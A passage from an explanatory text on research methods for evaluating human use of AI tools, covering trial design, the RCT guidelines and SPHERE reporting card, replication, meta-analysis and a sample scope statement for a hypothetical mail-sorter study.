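METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which the researchers set the tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but it would make recruitment harder and reduce the trial's statistical power. Or it could restrict AI on only a tenth of the tasks. More people might accept that, but the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision.

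If a study compares a popular mail sorter with sorting by hand, people may also be unwilling to give up the sorter. They would be more willing to use last year's version, but that comparison shows only whether the update helps, not whether the sorter is worth having.

### Trial guidelines and a reporting card

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* organises its advice under five principles.

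| Principle | What a reader should ask | How the mail-sorter study could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the measure capture what it is named after? | A trust rating stands in for reliance |
| Internal validity | Did the tool cause the difference? | One group gets a better tutorial |
| External validity | Which people, tasks and systems does the result cover? | Students take part, but the paper describes "users" |
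| Statistical conclusion validity | How large and how certain is the effect? | Twelve people take part, and the paper gives no interval |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check the work and repeat it? | The paper leaves out the classifier's settings |

The 33 guidelines turn these principles into steps such as defining the population, recording how much people used the AI, and stating where the result should not be applied.

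The strictest guideline sets the significance threshold for new claims about the effects of AI at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By the paper's estimate, a study with 30 people per group has less than 20% power to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. That estimate is consistent with the stricter threshold, where power is about 10%. At 0.05, power is about one third, which is still poor.

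For the mail sorter, the stricter threshold would raise the number of complete sets needed from 100 to about 170, or 510 people. A sample that large may be justified when a government will base a rule on the result. It is excessive for choosing between two screen layouts, where a false positive does little harm.

According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The advice on validity draws on decades of work in other fields, but the adaptations to AI are new.

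SPHERE, the reporting card from Ma and colleagues, is much shorter. Researchers fill in what they evaluated, how, with whom, for how long, and how they checked that the evaluation was sound. The card for AngleKindling records 12 professional journalists, sessions of up to an hour, a comparison with another tool, and variation in the order of the tools. A reader can quickly see that the study had suitable participants but provides no evidence about long-term use.

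Ma and colleagues used the same headings to review 39 papers, most of which had small samples. Of the 25 that measured a system's practical value in numbers, eight reported only users' ratings.

They also had two doctoral students plan how to repeat a study from outside their own field, first from the paper alone and then with its card. The plans became more detailed and accurate with the card. From the paper alone, one student had missed an automated evaluation and a case study. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the card, because there were only two students and a second look at the task may itself have improved their plans. The SPHERE card has no line for the model version, so researchers should add one.

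### Replication and meta-analysis

The most direct way to learn whether a result carries over is to repeat the study. An exact replication uses the same materials with new participants to test whether the original result was luck. A varied replication changes something on purpose, such as testing nurses instead of students. If it fails, either the original result was wrong or the change mattered. Including a group that repeats the original conditions helps show which explanation is right.

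*Principles and Guidelines* reports that in large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of published claims held up when researchers collected new data, and the new effects were typically less than half as large as the original ones. The rate for interactive machine learning could be higher or lower. A team repeating a study that found a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with 26 people per group should still plan for a difference of 0.4, which takes 100 people per group.

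Meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The usual weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. Suppose three studies find that word controls improve F1 by 5, 3 and 4 points, with standard errors of 3, 2 and 4. None of these results is significant on its own. The weights are 0.111, 0.250 and 0.063, so the combined estimate is

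(5 × 0.111 + 3 × 0.250 + 4 × 0.063) / (0.111 + 0.250 + 0.063) = 3.7 points,

with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 6.7. This simple version assumes that the true benefit is the same in all three studies. If it varies between tools or groups of people, the interval should be wider.

The studies rarely measure the same thing. One reports F1, another reports how much control people felt they had, and a third reports how many of the model's outputs people predicted correctly. Researchers can convert each result to standard deviations, but a gain in felt control still isn't equivalent to a gain in F1. The conversion can also make identical results look different. A four-point gain in F1 is 0.4 standard deviations if people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.8 if the standard deviation is 5 points.

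Researchers could agree on a few shared measures, such as accuracy on unseen cases and a 20-item prediction test, and add any others their study needs. They should also publish averages, standard deviations and group sizes, and preferably each participant's data, so that others can calculate a common measure later.

### Is it enough to inform the next design?

Many designers would say that this is too much to require of a tool evaluation, which only needs to help them improve the next design. In *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, Greenberg and Buxton (2008) make a strong case for a related view. An early design is like a sketch, they argue, and testing it as if it were nearly finished can lead a team to abandon a promising idea over faults it would have fixed anyway. Testing can also lead a team to refine its first idea when it should be comparing several.

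Greenberg and Buxton give the example of Sketchpad, a 1963 drawing program that strongly influenced computer graphics. Its creator, Ivan Sutherland, did not run a usability evaluation, and they think Sketchpad would probably have done badly in one because of its complicated controls and poor display. They would rather inventors explain their reasoning, describe the alternatives they considered and submit the design to criticism. Testing an early version can contribute to that discussion without proving anything.

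They are also sceptical of what many published evaluations prove. Researchers tend to test a new technique in a situation that favours it, and it would be surprising if they couldn't find one where it beat the old technique.

Greenberg and Buxton make a good argument against demanding a 300-person experiment for every prototype. However, Sketchpad and their other historical examples are famous because they succeeded, and a list of untested ideas that failed would be much longer. Greenberg and Buxton still want rigorous tests of modest variations on established ideas, using experiments that try hard to prove a claim wrong, and they want the field to publish more replications.

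Even a result used only to decide on the next design must carry over at least to the people who will use that design. If five students like an explanation that nurses would find misleading, the team will improve the wrong thing. Experienced designers who critique the explanation may miss the mistake too, because people's reactions to an explanation can differ from its effect, as they did in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment.

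The evidence a team needs depends on what it claims. A study of six people is enough to support a statement such as "three of six people overlooked the word bars, so we made them larger". To claim that word bars help people correct a classifier, the team needs a comparison, a suitable sample and a clear statement of where the result applies.

### A statement of scope

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for such a statement. It covers the people and task, the tool, the size of the effect and its interval, the comparison, the length of the study and the limits of the claim. Suppose the mail-sorter study is complete, and the trainers with word controls did better by five points of F1. Its authors could write:

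> We randomly assigned 200 adults in the United Kingdom to train a mail sorter with or without word controls. All of them used email daily, and none had training in machine learning. Both groups saw the same explanations, started with the same ten labelled posts, and sorted public posts about hockey and baseball in a single session. After 25 minutes, sorters trained with word controls had an average F1 score 5 points higher on unseen posts than sorters trained only by labelling messages (95% interval 2.2 to 7.8). We collected the data between January and March 2027 with version 1.2 of the sorter, which counts a short list of words and does not use a language model. When we retrained the sorters on every word in the labelled messages, we no longer detected a benefit, so we claim it only for sorters with a short word list. We did not test private mail, more than two folders, topics that people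 find hard to tell apart, or use over several weeks, and predicting how the controls would perform in any of these cases would require further evidence.
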